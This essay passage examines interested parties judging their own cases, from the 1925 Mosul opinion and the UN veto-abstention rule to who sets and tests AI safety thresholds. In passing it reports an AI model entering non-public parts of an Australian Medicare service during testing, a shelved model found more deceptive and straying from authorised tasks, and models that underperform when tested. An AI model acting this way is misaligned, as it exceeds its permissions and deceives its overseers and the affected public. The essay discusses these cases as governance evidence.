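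Rivalry among the five permanent members protected other countries on one point. Earlier drafts would have authorised states to stop and search ships suspected of carrying weapons materials, and China had that clause removed. The five probably had more of a shared interest on disarmament, and critics got less there. The final preamble reaffirms that states must fulfil their disarmament obligations, but the resolution sets no new disarmament duty or deadline. Germany, which voted for the resolution, said it would have preferred disarmament to appear in the operative part as well.

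### What the text of an AI treaty would show

The argument from generality holds when a limit that hurts other states would hurt its makers in much the same way, and when the makers cannot easily escape it later. It fails when they have exempted themselves. When a rule binds everyone but burdens its makers much less, the strength of the argument depends on how much the rule actually burdens them.

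Much of this is visible in a treaty's wording. The first thing to check is the grammatical subject of each duty. A clause on inspections that begins "each party" binds the makers too, whereas Article III of the nuclear treaty begins "Each non-nuclear-weapon State Party". A past date in the definition of a "frontier AI state" would probably signal a permanent upper tier, but one in the definition of a "covered model" would be less serious, because models go out of date. Words such as "private", "civilian" or "commercial" may exempt governments without mentioning them.

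It is hard to tell how much the threshold constrains the parties without comparing it with the models that existed when they signed. A limit of 6 × 10^26 operations would let both A and B carry on as they were, even though it looks strict. The comparison would require a list of each party's largest models and the models it planned to train, which governments might not want to publish.

If the treaty contains an exemption, the terms of the bargain matter most. C and D should look for dates and quantities in A and B's promises to them, and should be suspicious if only their own duties have deadlines. They should also read the amendment clause, because if A and B can each veto any change, the exemption will last as long as either wants it.

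A fairer treaty could reverse that default by having the exemption expire after three years unless C and D voted to renew it. Inspectors could examine the exempt models in the meantime. A and B would then lose their models if they failed to deliver what they had promised, so they would have a reason not to delay. They might refuse to sign on those terms, but C and D would at least learn from the refusal how far to trust the promises.

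## Interested states voting on particular disputes

A treaty's wording can settle whom a rule binds, but its parties will still disagree about whether one of them has broken it. International bodies often settle such disagreements by a vote of governments, and the accused state may be one of the voters. This seems to violate the maxim against judging one's own case, unless the maxim doesn't apply to a body as political as a council of diplomats. An international court faced that question in 1925, and the drafters of the United Nations Charter faced it twenty years later.

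### The Mosul opinion

After the First World War, Britain governed Iraq under a mandate from the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN. Britain wanted Iraq to include the province of Mosul, which Turkey claimed. At the peace conference in Lausanne, the British foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, proposed arbitration, but the Turkish delegate, Ismet Pasha, refused. As a compromise, Article 3 of the Treaty of Lausanne, signed in July 1923, gave the two governments nine months to agree on a frontier. If they failed, the dispute would go to the League's Council, a body of governments on which Britain had a permanent seat.

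They failed. Turkey had not yet joined the League, but it took a seat at the Council table for this dispute, and in September 1924 both governments promised to accept the Council's decision in advance. A year later they disagreed about what they had promised. Britain said Article 3 made the Council an arbitrator, while Turkey said the Council could only help the two sides reach a solution they both accepted. The Council asked the League's court, the Permanent Court of International Justice, whether its decision would be binding, whether it had to be unanimous, and whether Britain and Turkey could vote. Turkey replied that these were political questions and sent nobody to the hearings, so the judges heard only Britain's lawyer.

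The court gave its opinion on 21 November 1925, and the United Nations' *Summaries of Judgments, Advisory Opinions and Orders* (2012) sets out the reasoning. Article 3 was meant to fix a frontier, which has to be definite, so if the two sides could not agree, a third party had to make a binding decision. The Council could normally only recommend a solution, but states can agree beforehand to treat a recommendation as binding. The decision also had to be unanimous, because the League's founding treaty, the Covenant, required unanimity unless it said otherwise.

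If the votes of Britain and Turkey counted, either government could veto any frontier it disliked, and Article 3 could not guarantee a settlement. Several clauses of the Covenant already excluded the parties' votes when the Council checked for unanimity. The court therefore held that both states could join in the discussion and vote, but that the Council should not count their votes. In support, it cited the "well-known rule that no one can be judge in his own suit".

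This remedy is milder than recusal, since Turkey kept its seat and could still try to persuade the others. It also treated the two sides alike, which meets Hobbes's concern for fairness between them as well as his concern for accuracy. But it excluded only the parties' votes, so those of France, Italy and Japan, which had been Britain's allies in the war, still counted.

When the Council took up the opinion in December, the Turkish representative argued that adopting it also required unanimity, including his own vote. The Council overruled him and adopted the opinion without counting either party's vote. This was circular, because the Council in effect used the rule to decide whether to accept it. Counting Turkey's vote would have been circular too, because a party would then have decided whether parties' votes count. Eight days later the Council fixed the frontier along a provisional line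 from the previous year, which left Mosul in Iraq. Turkey accepted the frontier in a treaty with Britain and Iraq in June 1926.

### Lauterpacht and Jeutner

The international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht admired the court's determination in the opinion to make the Covenant achieve its purpose, but he admitted that the opinion departed from the letter of the text and called it a "bold piece of judicial legislation". Valentin Jeutner quotes him in Völkerrechtsblog's *Judicial imperialism and the PCIJ's interpretation of the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne* (2019), which is much more critical of the opinion.

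Jeutner objects that Article 15, the main Covenant clause the court relied on, concerned recommendations that states were free to ignore, whereas this decision would move a border. He also thinks the maxim had no place in the opinion, because it exists to keep judges impartial in judicial proceedings, and the Council's members were political representatives dealing with a political dispute. If the maxim applied to politics, he argues, the votes of states affected by a measure could never count, which would be absurd.

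Jeutner's point about Article 15 is about consent. A state that loses a vote on a recommendation loses little, so it matters more whether Turkey had agreed to a binding decision. Jeutner thinks it had not, citing Curzon's assurance during the negotiations that no decision would be reached without Turkey's consent. But if a state did agree to let others decide, there is more reason to exclude its vote on a binding decision than on a recommendation, because it has more to gain from judging its own case.

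The argument about political voting applies to a broader ruling than the one the court gave. The Council was setting one frontier between two named states, on evidence about one territory. The opinion would not stop a state from voting on a general measure that affected it, such as a rule about all frontiers. The maxim is also not limited to courts, since Coke applied it to the censors in Bonham's Case.

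Jeutner's argument about how much the ruling can prove is stronger. The court used the maxim to help interpret an unclear treaty, much as Blackstone would have let judges use it to interpret an unclear statute. It did not hold that states could never agree to count the parties' votes. Jeutner adds that the ruling led Turkey to withdraw from the proceedings and delay joining the League for almost ten years, and that the Council did not follow the court's reasoning in 1931, when Japan invaded China.

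### The duty to abstain in the UN Charter

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, the paragraph that gives the Security Council's five permanent members their veto, also contains a version of the Mosul rule. In decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting". The duty also covers decisions about settling local disputes through regional bodies. It doesn't cover decisions under Chapter VII, which allows the Council to impose sanctions or authorise force.

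The American and British negotiators argued that no member should be a judge in its own cause, and wanted to require parties to abstain even when the Council was considering enforcement. The Soviet Union opposed any limit on its veto. The text was a compromise, agreed at the Yalta conference in February 1945 as part of a deal on voting.

*Living with the Veto* (2026), by the non-profit organisation Security Council Report, quotes the sponsoring governments' defence of the veto, which was that the permanent members could not be expected to take on a duty to act because of "a decision in which they had not concurred". This is a fair reason to let a state refuse to send its own troops, but a poor reason to let a state accused of aggression stop everyone else from acting against it.

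The compromise is the reverse of what the maxim would suggest. A party must abstain when the Council is making a recommendation, which the party can usually ignore, but it may vote, and even use a veto, when the Council is deciding whether to punish it. Justice Cory's scale for Canadian boards did the opposite, setting stricter standards the closer a decision came to a judgment. The Mosul opinion also concerned a binding decision. The Charter's line reflects what the great powers would accept in 1945 rather than a theory of impartiality.

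### Six members in almost seventy years

States have seldom obeyed even this limited duty. In 2014, Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* counted only six Council members that had ever abstained or stayed out of a vote because of it, whether or not they cited the article.

| Member | Dispute | Years | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and Britain | Their troops in Lebanon and Syria | 1946 | Proposals on withdrawal |
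| Britain | Corfu Channel, with Albania | 1947 | 2 |
| Britain | Egypt's complaint against it | 1947 | 11 |
| Egypt | Palestine | 1950 | 1 |
| India | India and Pakistan | 1950–51 | 6 |
| Pakistan | India and Pakistan | 1952–53 | 1 |
| Argentina | Israel's abduction of Adolf Eichmann | 1960 | 1 |

Elected members gave up little in most of these abstentions, because they cannot block a resolution that has enough support. The best evidence that the duty once had some effect is that Britain abstained eleven times in 1947, when it was the accused and had a veto. An example from 1946 is less clear, because France and Britain abstained but objected to the Council president's ruling that a dispute existed.

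States have come close to applying Article 27(3) twice since 1960. In 1978 the United States abstained "in the spirit of" the article when the Council criticised it for admitting Ian Smith, the leader of the white-minority government in Rhodesia. In 1980 Britain stayed out of a vote on Rhodesia, which it was then administering, but did not mention the article. *Living with the Veto* gives no later example. It cites the legal scholar Enrico Milano, who counted 16 breaches of the article between 1952 and 1990.

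States that voted in their own disputes usually avoided the duty to abstain by relying on its wording. The duty applies only to a "dispute", so a member could call the matter a "situation". When Libya objected in 1992 to Britain, France and the United States voting on a resolution about the Lockerbie bombing, Britain replied that the Council was dealing with a situation created by Libya's failure to answer accusations of terrorism. A member could also claim that the Council was acting under Chapter VII, where the duty does not apply. That claim is hard to disprove because resolutions seldom mention Chapter VI.

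In 1976, France vetoed a Security Council resolution about its planned referendum on the island of Mayotte, which the Comoros also claimed. Several elected members questioned its right to vote. The French delegate replied that the Council had for years let states vote on matters that concerned them. The Council's president then said that members had to raise such objections before a vote.

In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its planned referendum in Crimea, and no Council member mentioned the duty to abstain. Security Council Report suggests that the other four permanent members may have wanted to avoid questions about their own votes. In its article that year, the organisation concluded that the duty seemed to have vanished by "tacit agreement".

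### Attempts at revival since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made that conclusion look premature. On 25 February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring its aggression. Norway, then an elected member, said after the vote that Russia should have abstained because it was a party to the dispute. Ecuador, Sierra Leone and Slovenia later made similar complaints while on the Council. In September 2024 the UN's members adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad political declaration that calls for states to follow Article 27(3) in full.

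In February 2025 Russia vetoed two European amendments to an American resolution on Ukraine. According to the United Nations, Liechtenstein's delegate told the General Assembly that Russia should have abstained because the resolution itself implied that it was a party to the dispute. That November, speakers from nine countries outside the Security Council, some representing larger groups, called for members to obey the abstention rule. The nine included Singapore and Paraguay as well as several European states, but no Council member joined their call.

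The most concrete proposal is a draft General Assembly resolution that Liechtenstein and 13 other states circulated in March 2026. It would define "party to a dispute" and call on Council members to apply the definition (Security Council Report, *April 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). In June, Liechtenstein's ambassador, Christian Wenaweser (2026), spoke of increasing calls for full implementation. But *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session* (Gaston, 2026) reports that nobody had formally put the draft before the Assembly in that session, which ended in September.

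States have found it easier to agree on publicity. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution* reports that the Assembly decided in April 2022 to hold a debate, normally within ten working days, after any veto. A permanent member can still veto, but other states can respond in public. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that the Assembly held such a debate on 1 October 2026, after China and Russia vetoed an American-backed panel of experts on sanctions against Iran. The duty to abstain would probably not have affected that veto, because it does not cover Chapter VII decisions such as sanctions, and a state that protects another is not usually a party to the other's dispute.

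### Who decides that a state is a party

The Council would have trouble applying the rule even if it wanted to. In 1971 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, said that the rule applies only after the Council has determined that a dispute exists and which members are parties to it. The permanent members claim a veto over whether a question is procedural, and so over whether they may veto it, which lawyers call the double veto. An accused permanent member could use it to block the finding that it is a party, and would then be free to vote on the dispute.

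In 1925 the League's Council avoided this problem by excluding the parties from the preliminary vote as well. Some lawyers argue that the Security Council must do the same, because the duty would otherwise have no effect on permanent members. The Security Council has never voted on the question.

Kato (2025), in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*, suggests using the text of the draft resolution to identify the parties. This could avoid an argument in cases such as Ukraine, where the text makes the parties obvious. However, it would also let whoever writes the draft remove a rival's vote by describing the rival as a party.

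An AI treaty would need its own definition of a party to a dispute, because the accused would often be a company. If inspectors suspected an American developer of training a model above the limit, the United States could say that the dispute was between the developer and the inspectors, so it was free to vote. The treaty could prevent this by always treating the state where the training took place as a party and automatically excluding its vote. It would also have to decide whether a state that gives another substantial military or diplomatic support counts as a party, which Council members have discussed but never settled.

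### Russia's complaint about biological weapons

The closest parallel to a vote on AI compliance took place on 2 November 2022, when the Security Council voted on a Russian complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention. The 1972 convention bans developing or possessing biological weapons, but it set up no inspectorate. Under Article VI, a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, which may then investigate. Russia was the first state to use this procedure.

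In March 2022 Russia claimed that the United States was running at least 30 laboratories in Ukraine that worked on making diseases such as plague and anthrax more dangerous. The United States denied it, and the UN's disarmament chief said that the UN knew of no such weapons programme. In September, 89 members of the Biological Weapons Convention met in Geneva to discuss the claims and reached no agreement. Russia then lodged a complaint with the UN Security Council, along with a draft resolution that would have created a commission of all 15 Council members to investigate within four weeks. The commission would have included both Russia, the accuser, and the United States, one of the accused. Ukraine, the other accused state, was not on the Council and would have had no seat.

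Russia and China voted for the draft. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and all ten elected members abstained. So both the accuser and one of the accused voted on whether to investigate.

There is a good argument that neither Russia nor the United States should have voted. The Council's general power to investigate disputes comes from Article 34, in Chapter VI of the Charter. Russia's draft contained none of the usual language of Chapter VII, and the two governments were plainly in dispute over whether the United States had broken the convention. On that reading, Article 27(3) required both to abstain. The draft had no chance of passing, so the United States could have abstained without risking its adoption and challenged Russia to do the same. But abstaining would have set a precedent that other states could later use against the United States.

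Abstention would not have changed the result. The draft needed nine votes in favour, and without Russia's it would have had one. Several elected members, including Mexico and Norway, said that Russia had not produced enough evidence. In the AI case, one argument for letting an accused state vote is that it needs protection from malicious complaints. Here, members that were neither accuser nor accused refused to support a weak complaint, so the accused state's vote was not needed to defeat it.

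Suppose the evidence had been strong enough to persuade all ten elected members to vote with Russia and China. The draft would have had 12 votes, and the American veto would still have defeated it. If the United States had abstained, Britain or France could have vetoed the investigation instead. If an investigation had gone ahead and found a breach, the United States could have voted again on sanctions under Chapter VII. The duty to abstain could therefore have allowed an investigation only if the accused state's allies did not veto it, and it could not have secured a penalty.

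During negotiations on the convention, a proposal that the permanent members give up their veto over investigations failed. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a stronger safeguard. If one member demands an inspection of another, the treaty's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority, and neither state may take part in that decision. An accused state's allies therefore need broad support to block an inspection. The rule went untested in the treaty's first 25 years because no member demanded such an inspection.

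### What would show that the duty still binds

Members of the UN Security Council have broken the duty to abstain for decades without penalty, but hardly any have said that it doesn't exist. When Britain called Lockerbie a situation rather than a dispute, it was arguing that the duty did not apply to that vote, and so implicitly accepting that the duty exists. France's statement in 1976 came closest to rejecting the duty outright, and other members protested. Kato concludes that the duty is still valid law, and the protests since 2022 make it harder to claim that states have quietly agreed to drop it.

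Both kinds of evidence are rather weak, though. A state gives up almost nothing by offering an excuse. Most of the recent protests were about Russia's vetoes, and most came from states that have no veto to lose. The protests would be stronger evidence if the same governments objected as loudly when the United States, Britain or France voted in its own dispute.

A permanent member would provide much better evidence by citing the article and abstaining when its vote would have defeated the resolution. A permanent member that told an ally to abstain would also be accepting a limit that it might later face itself. Or the Council could refuse to count a party's vote. The League's Council did so in 1925, and the jurist Hans Kelsen argued in 1950 that the Charter required it.

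The duty to abstain would look nearly defunct if a permanent member declared that it had lapsed and few states objected. Even that would not prove that governments reject the maxim in particular disputes, because they might still accept it where a treaty automatically excludes the parties' votes, and have given up only on a rule that each powerful state applies to itself. The Assembly draft of March 2026 could provide some of this evidence if its sponsors bring it to a vote, because the five permanent members would have to vote on whether to revive the duty and would probably have to explain their votes.

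## Who sets and applies AI thresholds now, and who else could

When the League's Council stopped counting the votes of Britain and Turkey, it still had enough other members to fix the frontier. An AI regime that excluded everyone with a stake might have nobody left who understood the models or could get access to them. How serious that problem is depends on who sets and applies the thresholds now and who else could do it.

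### Developers and the European Commission

Developers set most AI thresholds themselves and judge whether their own models cross them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to state the level at which severe risks from its models would become intolerable, to assess whether a model had reached it, and to stop developing or releasing a model if safeguards could not bring the risk below that level. The commitments mention input from "trusted actors", including a company's home government where appropriate, but each company makes the final decision on where to set the threshold and whether a model has crossed it.

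In the European Union, the Commission can amend the compute threshold, designate individual models and fine their providers. It has less revenue at stake than the American and Chinese governments do, because few of the leading developers are European. But that doesn't make it neutral, because European companies compete with American ones, and a limit that only the largest American models reach would cost European industry very little.

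Unlike most outsiders, the Commission can also demand access to companies' models without waiting for their governments to join a treaty, because the companies want to sell in Europe. A company can avoid this by keeping a model off the European market, but Europeans would still be in danger if that model helped someone start an epidemic elsewhere.

### The American and Chinese dialogue

The United States and China, whose developers build the most capable models, have only begun to discuss common rules. In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Afterwards Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026)). China's commerce ministry described the two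 sides' first AI dialogue as part of that month's trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)), so the officials discussing shared dangers were also bargaining for their own industries.

A few days later President Xi Jinping visited Washington, and both governments announced an incident channel and a further dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing methods would leave each country free to choose its own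 limits and test its own models.

It is unclear whether the November round of the China-U.S. AI dialogue took place. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the Chinese state news agency's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention a session of the dialogue. Five days later, a Caixin commentary by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as set for November. Abiri points out that an incident channel only helps after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

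The presidents did agree on some general aims. Trump told NBC that both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This second aim would restrict both countries in the same way, which is what Rousseau wanted from a law. But unless the two agree otherwise, each government will decide for its own forces which operations are "major" and how much a human must do to count as involved.

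### Who decides what counts as an incident

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has published a definition of a reportable incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found on 17 November that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel, which incidents qualified or what either side should do after an alert. Chinese officials seem aware of this gap. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed questions for the November talks in its post *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. They included what counts as a major risk, which events a government must report and how quickly, and what should happen if it fails to report one.

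Until the two governments settle those questions, the government whose company caused an incident will in practice decide whether it was serious enough to mention. It would be judging a particular event that it would be embarrassed to report. Both governments could also gain from a loose definition of a serious incident, since neither wants to tell its rival about its failures.

EconoTimes describes an incident that shows how hard the definition will be. In June 2026, while OpenAI was training and evaluating a model, the model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and the prime minister called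 its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

An American official could reasonably have decided that this was too small to report to China. An Australian official would have wanted to know within hours, but Australia is not part of the channel. So even an honest American official acting under a bilateral agreement might have ignored the country that suffered the breach.

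The World Health Organization (WHO) narrows this kind of discretion through the International Health Regulations (2005). A government that learns of a possible health emergency must answer four questions: whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread across borders, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The WHO can also follow up reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them. Its director-general decides whether the event is an international emergency after hearing from a committee of experts.

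The government still answers the four questions about itself, and it has a reason to play down an outbreak that would hurt its trade. But other countries can compare its answers with a published list, and it does not control every source of information or the final decision. The questions for AI might be whether a model had left its test environment, entered someone else's system, or continued after its developer tried to stop it. The Medicare breach would meet at least the second condition. A list meant to protect countries like Australia would have to come from a larger group than the two governments.

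### What experts thought in 2024

The best evidence of what specialists think about letting interested parties set thresholds is a survey by Schuett and colleagues, which the OECD ran with researchers at Oxford and elsewhere. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part, though not all of them answered every question. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

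| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the process of setting thresholds | 1.54 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds now, but governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The two highest scores in the table were also the highest of all 98 statements. The experts objected much more to companies setting thresholds alone than to governments doing so. Of the options offered, they most supported panels of different stakeholders.

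This is evidence against the judges-only view as a description of what specialists worry about. They saw conflicts of interest as a problem when someone is writing the limit, before any model is judged. But the statement was only that such conflicts "can" influence the process, so someone who thought the effect was usually small could still strongly agree.

The survey had no matching statement about conflicts of interest in testing models, so the scores can't show whether the experts thought bias was worse in setting thresholds or in testing. In a better survey, all participants would read about the same government with a stake in the same company. Half would be told that the government sets the threshold and half that it runs the test, and both groups would rate how much they trust the result. The statement about governments also did not distinguish a government that hosts a leading developer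 from one that does not, or a single government from an assembly of a hundred.

The participants' own interests may have affected their answers. The idea that a company should notify an independent public body when its model exceeds a capability threshold got a mean score of 1.33 from people outside the private sector and 0.5 from people in it. Private-sector participants also tended to reject using compute thresholds to pick out models for closer scrutiny, while the others tended to support it. The private-sector group was small, and its members may have known more about the practical difficulties. Still, Madison would have predicted a difference in this direction. Nearly a third of those who gave a location lived in the United States, so the results are also a poor guide to what most countries would accept.

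### Loosened standards and a shelved model

The record of companies that judge themselves is stronger evidence than opinions about bias, and some of it supports the maxim. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers for which its Preparedness Framework sets thresholds, and said it would address persuasion through other policies. The following month Anthropic narrowed its security standard for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. The standard no longer required protection against theft by "sophisticated insiders", such as employees with lasting access to the systems that handle the model. About a week later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it had placed under that standard.

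These changes don't prove that either company acted from self-interest. A neutral regulator also revises its rules, and it may learn what a rule requires only when the first real case is close. Protecting a model against a company's own engineers is very difficult, and Anthropic may have thought it had promised more than anyone could deliver. But a company that revises a standard just before having to meet it knows how much the old standard would have burdened it, so its revision is partly a judgment in its own case.

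The most striking evidence on the other side is from September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. It had planned to release the model in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, found that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

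This decision was expensive for OpenAI, since competitors were ready to take its customers. It shows that a developer can apply its own standard against its immediate interest. Anyone who thinks that interested judges always rule in their own favor has to explain this decision.

However, OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and businesses that let it work on their systems would be among the first to suffer. A model that gives a few people useful advice about pathogens could still be an excellent product for everyone else. OpenAI's interests therefore match the public's more closely on the faults it reported than on some of the dangers a treaty would aim to prevent. The case is good evidence that self-judging works when a company's customers bear the harm, but much weaker evidence that it works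 when the harm falls on people who aren't its customers.

Outsiders also see a biased sample of these decisions, because a shelved release makes the news, while a company that interprets a borderline score in its own favour may leave no public trace. An independent team could learn more by repeating the tests on the last twenty models that developers had cleared, using the original protocols, and counting how many verdicts it would reverse. If it reversed very few, the case for taking these decisions away from developers would be much weaker. If most of the reversals involved models close to a limit, developers could keep judging the easy cases, and only models near a limit could go to outside testers.

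### Who else could choose a threshold

A scientific panel is the obvious substitute for interested governments. The UN General Assembly created one in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, so Americans and Chinese can take part without dominating it. But the panel cannot set limits, because the Assembly asked it for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

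Such a panel could turn a risk threshold into a capability threshold if governments shared their intelligence about possible attackers. It would have less authority to choose the risk threshold itself, because forty scientists have no special right to decide how many deaths a year the rest of the world should risk in return for better medicines.

A wider assembly of states could make that choice. The UN's food standards body, the Codex Alimentarius Commission, already works roughly this way. Independent scientists assess how much of a substance people can safely eat, and member states then vote on the limit. In 2012 the members voted on limits for residues of ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The scientists had found the proposed limits safe. The United States, which exports a lot of meat from treated animals, supported the limits, while the European Union and China,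 which banned the drug, opposed them. The limits passed by 69 votes to 67.

None of the main exporters or importers had to stand aside, and the vote did not end the dispute, because the European Union kept its ban. A large assembly therefore doesn't remove conflicts of interest. It does bring in many states with only a small stake, and the result was so close that their votes were decisive. An AI assembly would have the same advantage over a committee of two, but it would also include states that wanted access to American or Chinese models and might trade their votes for it.

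Voting rules can deal with some of this. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, lets its members tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting. The new limit then binds every member, including those that voted against it. In practice the members have relied on consensus, but each group knows it can't outvote the other.

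An AI treaty could require separate majorities of the states that host leading developers and of all the other members. If the first group contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. If it contained five states, any three would form a majority, and neither the United States nor China could block a limit alone. Drafters could expand the group from two states to five by lowering the amount of computing power a state needs to qualify, so a seemingly technical choice would greatly affect who controls the threshold.

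Advocates of a strict ban have tended to accept a central role for the United States and China. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the two countries. The coalition would limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and inspectors would track AI chips to check compliance. The two governments control or could pressure much of the world's chip supply, so it is hard to see who else could enforce such a ban.

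Basing the threshold on computing power also changes where bias can enter. An inspector who counts chips and hours has much less room for lenient interpretation than one who decides how to prompt a model. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power, so someone would have to lower the limit over time. Deciding whether to revise it would then matter more than judging compliance. If the coalition's leaders made that decision, they would control the part of the process where self-interest is hardest to detect.

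### Testers from other countries

Several governments in countries without a leading AI developer can already test models. Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore and South Korea have public institutes that do this, and they have taken part in joint tests with the United States and others. Britain's institute has tested American models before their release. Independent organisations such as the American nonprofit METR do similar work. So there are already evaluators with less at stake than developers, although most of them depend on developers for access to the models.

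Their neutrality has limits as well. Britain is a close ally of the United States and wants American companies to invest there. A nonprofit that publishes a harsh report may lose access to the developer's next model. These interests are weaker than a government's stake in its own industry, but a regime should still prevent a developer from choosing its own tester. The regime could draw testers by lot from an approved list and pay them from a common fund.

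The United States has tried something like the alternative, in which each power tests the other's models. In September 2025 the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that they performed worse than American models and were much easier to hijack with malicious instructions. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the findings as proof of American dominance. His remarks don't invalidate the tests, and a rival has good reason to look hard for faults. But Chinese officials would be very unlikely to accept findings from a body overseen by a minister who celebrated them. According to AsiaOne, Bessent has since said that American companies must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

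DeepSeek had published the weights of its models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so the Americans could test them without the company's permission. Any competent institute can do the same with any model whose weights are public. Access is much harder to get when a company keeps its models on its own computers, as the leading American companies do.

Lack of skill can do as much damage as bias. In the earlier test with 100 tasks and a limit of 50, suppose that a skilled user could get a score of 52 from a model. An institute in the developer's own country makes lenient choices and reports 47. An institute in a rival country makes strict ones and reports 57. A neutral institute with little experience writes poor prompts, misses some of the model's abilities, and reports 46, so it clears a dangerous model by a wider margin than the lenient institute did.

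Combining the results does not reliably solve this. The two biased scores average 52, which is correct only because the biases happen to be equal. If the rival knew that the regime would average the scores, it could report 67 and raise the average to 57. Taking the median of all three scores would prevent this, but the median is 47, because the home institute and the inexperienced one both score too low. A neutral tester is useful only if it is also good at finding what a model can do.

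The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has dealt with the same problem with the laboratories that analyse its samples. Laboratories in many countries can apply, but they must first pass a series of tests in which they identify unknown chemicals, and they must keep passing to stay on the list. The OPCW sends the samples to more than one laboratory. An AI regime could test its testers in a similar way by giving them models in which somebody has hidden a dangerous ability.

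This system worked under pressure in 2018, after someone poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England. A British government laboratory identified the poison as a nerve agent of a type first developed in the Soviet Union. Britain was accusing Russia, so the laboratory was working for a party to the dispute. Britain then asked the OPCW for help. The OPCW's inspectors collected their own samples, and its designated laboratories confirmed the identification. Russia had proposed taking part in a joint investigation, but the OPCW's executive council rejected this by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions.

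The neutral laboratories checked the result of the British laboratory, which had the expertise and was first on the scene. They determined only what the substance was, not who had used it. A national AI institute could likewise do the first evaluation of its country's models, and outside testers could repeat the parts that decided the verdict. That would take fewer outside experts than having them test everything.

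### Secrecy and certification

Testing a model for dangerous abilities requires more access than ordinary customers have. Testers may have to switch off the safeguards that stop the model from answering harmful questions, and some tests contain information that would help an attacker. A company would worry that a foreign tester might steal its methods, and a government would worry that the tester's computers were easier to hack than the company's.

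Testers can reduce this risk by working at the developer's site and taking away only the scores. But the developer could then show them a weaker model than the one it planned to use. A partial answer is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. The testers record the code, and an inspector later checks that the model in use has the same one. This check proves only that the files match, so it would not reveal a second model that the developer had never declared, or a model that had learned to perform badly when it detects a test.

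Certification is the easiest stage to hand to outsiders because the certifier can work from the testers' report and so needs less secret information than the testers do. A panel drawn from states without leading developers could read the report, question both the testers and the developer, and decide whether to certify. Its members would need to understand the methods, but not to possess the model or know how the company built it.

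Robert Trager, who also worked on the threshold survey, and other researchers suggested a less intrusive arrangement in 2023. An international organisation would certify states instead of companies. It would check whether each country's regulator met common standards, and members could refuse to trade in AI products with a country that failed. The proposal is modelled on civil aviation, where an international body audits national safety authorities and those authorities inspect the airlines.

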